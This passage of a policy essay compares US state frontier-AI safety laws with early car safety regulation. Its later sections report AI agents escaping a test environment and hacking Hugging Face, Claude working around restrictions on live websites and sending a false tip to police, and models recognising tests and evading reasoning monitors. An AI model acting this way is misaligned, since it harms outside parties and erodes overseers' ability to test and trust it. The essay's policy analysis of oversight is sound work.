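| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Where reports go | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
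| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

The training threshold may exclude many current models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If the states count operations as he does, the duties for frontier models don't apply to those Claude models. California's technology department must recommend changes to the threshold every year, but Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the department would still have to convince the legislature.

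### Disclosure instead of a safety standard

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for AI models. A similar car law would have let each carmaker publish the strength of its own seat belts and fined it only if the belts were weaker than it had claimed. North Carolina's 1961 law, by contrast, banned the sale of belts that could not hold 5,000 pounds.

Mandatory disclosure still strengthens a voluntary promise, because a company that secretly ignores its own framework now risks a fine. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change. A law of this kind would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its firm commitment to pause in February 2026.

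Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 were stricter. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have barred the release of some models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the bill also originally required outside audits. Technology companies pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to soften it, and Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025) concluded that the final law went no further in substance than SB 53. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that SB 53 had also become weaker after industry lobbying. Industry therefore continued to influence the rules after they moved from company policy into state law.

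The fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. The 1966 Act capped fines at $400,000, roughly $4 million today, so the amounts are comparable. But under that Act a court could also stop the sale of a car, and some states in the 1960s could refuse to register one. The AI laws rely on fines, which the state's attorney general has to pursue.

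California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 so far. The law's most obvious test came in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

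New York has been preparing to enforce its law. Developers have been able to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services since 10 November 2026. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The Financial Services office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), so it will start small. But it can charge large developers fees to cover its costs and write further reporting rules without a new statute, neither of which the states' joint vehicle commission could do.

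### Can one state change a national product?

Supporters and opponents of the state laws agree that the laws reach beyond state borders. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the three laws have created a national standard in practice. The Office of Congressman Gabe Evans complains in a letter to the Commerce Department that New York is becoming a "de facto national regulator". *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) compares the state laws with Europe's privacy law, which many companies chose to follow worldwide because running separate systems was more trouble.

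Seat belt anchorages spread for the same reason. A published safety framework spreads even more easily, because letting people in Texas read a document that California required costs the developer nothing extra. The same is true of the audit reports that Illinois will make developers publish.

The effect of a state law regulating the model itself is less clear. Nobody would train a separate frontier model for Illinois, so a rule that affected training would probably change the product everywhere, as the anchorage laws did. But a developer could respond to some other rules by adding a filter for users in that state or withholding the product there. That would be closer to Wisconsin's belt law, which dealers could satisfy by bolting belts into the cars they sold locally. No state has tried either kind of rule for frontier models, so the strong claim that one big state can make AI safer for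 the whole country is still a guess.

The usual complaint about fragmentation, that states will write conflicting rules, is justified very little for frontier models. It is somewhat justified for AI in general, since state legislatures introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, by Dunne's count. But three states adopted nearly the same frontier-model law in just over nine months without an interstate compact, whereas the first state took four years to join the vehicle equipment compact that Congress had approved. Where the frontier-model laws differ, a company can usually meet the strictest of them, for instance by reporting every incident within 24 hours.

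A shortage of expert staff could matter more, as it did for the states that never regulated steering columns. Companies' quarterly risk summaries are useful only if someone at the Office of Emergency Services can tell a good one from a bad one. Reason Foundation, which is generally sceptical of regulation, worries that the reports will become a formality. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would at least save each state from working everything out alone.

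### The fight over preemption

The Trump administration has wanted to get rid of state AI laws since 2025. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. The ban would have lasted ten years, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025). On 11 December Trump signed an executive order to pursue the same goal.

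The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The grounds it named include unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal law (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order also threatened states' federal funding. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, so the order's effect depended on judges and on how nervous the states were. The Justice Department created the task force on 9 January 2026. No other agency finished its share of the work by the order's March deadline (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

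Dunne credits the order with narrowing AI laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop the frontier AI laws. Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July.

For much of 2026, Congress seemed likely to override state AI laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have imposed a three-year block on state laws on developing AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act followed in July and would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic risk (summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, 2026). In September a Senate draft combined a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington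 block unsafe models*, 2026).

By 4 December the position had changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

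The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The government could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three.

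Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the Act's biggest problem. Federal officials met a much shorter deadline for the first car standards by copying tests from SAE and GSA, but a new AI regulator would have much less to copy.

The 1966 Act required states to match any federal standard in force. The 2025 order instead targeted state laws although there was no federal standard to replace them. The three current bills also differ from the Act, because they would make federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

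If states can exceed the minimum, AI developers won't get the uniform rules that carmakers got in 1966, and they could reasonably object if many states started writing their own tests. The history of car regulation suggests that the benefits would outweigh this drawback.

NHTSA took thirty years to tighten its height requirement for head restraints, and no state could set a stricter one for new cars in the meantime. The state AI laws could also make the rules uniform again, because a developer can comply by following a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois will accept one only if it requires outside audits as rigorous as the ones Illinois law requires.

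### What the incident records leave out

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Officials who act early may lock in bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law makes companies report what they learn in the meantime. Whether this works depends on which events companies must report.

*California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists four kinds of critical safety incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materializes, a loss of control that causes injury or major damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The first three count only after harm has occurred. The AI records, like Cornell's crash files, will therefore miss most alarming events in which nobody was hurt.

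A report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the event involved internal use of the model. California exempts these reports from its public records law, although Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York's reports are also exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help future attackers, but it also keeps outside researchers from checking the state's conclusions.

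On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents of a kind that state AI laws and incident records can miss. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

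In one July case, which Fortune reported that October, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A shorter legal deadline might not have helped. New York's 72 hours start when the developer identifies an incident, and California's 15 days start when it discovers one, so a company can take two months to notice an incident without missing either deadline. The false tip injured nobody and probably would not have counted as a reportable incident. The states could fix the threshold by rewriting a definition, but making companies notice incidents sooner would mean requiring them to monitor their models, which would regulate conduct rather than disclosure.

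Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, so they would have had no record of the tip until Anthropic published it. They also cannot show how often models fail, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks the models did. If reported incidents double while use triples, the rate has fallen by a third. Cornell had the same trouble comparing makes of car because it did not know how far people drove them.

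### Why AI has no crash test

Engineers can drive a car into a barrier at 30 mph and measure what happens to a dummy. The car behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, and the next car off the line will behave much like it, but it isn't safe to assume either of these things about an AI model.

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reported more signs of this than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore be safe, or it may have recognised the test, and evaluators are becoming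 less able to tell which by reading its reasoning.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, and investigators could find it. But an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and no one can yet read its weights well enough to rule that out.

Making tests more realistic should help, but it can also cause harm outside the test. Anthropic's evaluations reached real websites because the models had live internet access. Cutting off that access protects the websites but probably also makes it easier for the models to recognise the test. Crash laboratories don't have this trade-off, because their realistic tests don't hurt anyone outside the building.

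Tests are still worth running, because a failure is informative, and so is a result showing that an AI model lacks the skill to do something dangerous even when performing at its best. But they can't yet support a standard like GSA's for steering columns, where a car that passed had a column that would give way in a crash.

### Waiting for a count of deaths

By 1965 more than 47,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so researchers always had enough cases to study. The state AI laws mainly address disasters that would be rare and very large, and counting deaths would give almost no warning of them.

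Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a disaster is 5 percent a year. The chance of ten years without one is then 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the risk is low. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent a year with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 years without a disaster, and the models would be very different long before then.

A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning would justify almost any rule, since no amount of good news counts against it. That is a reason to look for evidence that arrives sooner. Garrett did this with door locks by counting how often doors opened, which was far more common than deaths. Escapes from test environments and evasions of safeguards could serve the same purpose for AI, if companies had to report them whether or not anyone was hurt. Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure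 that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.
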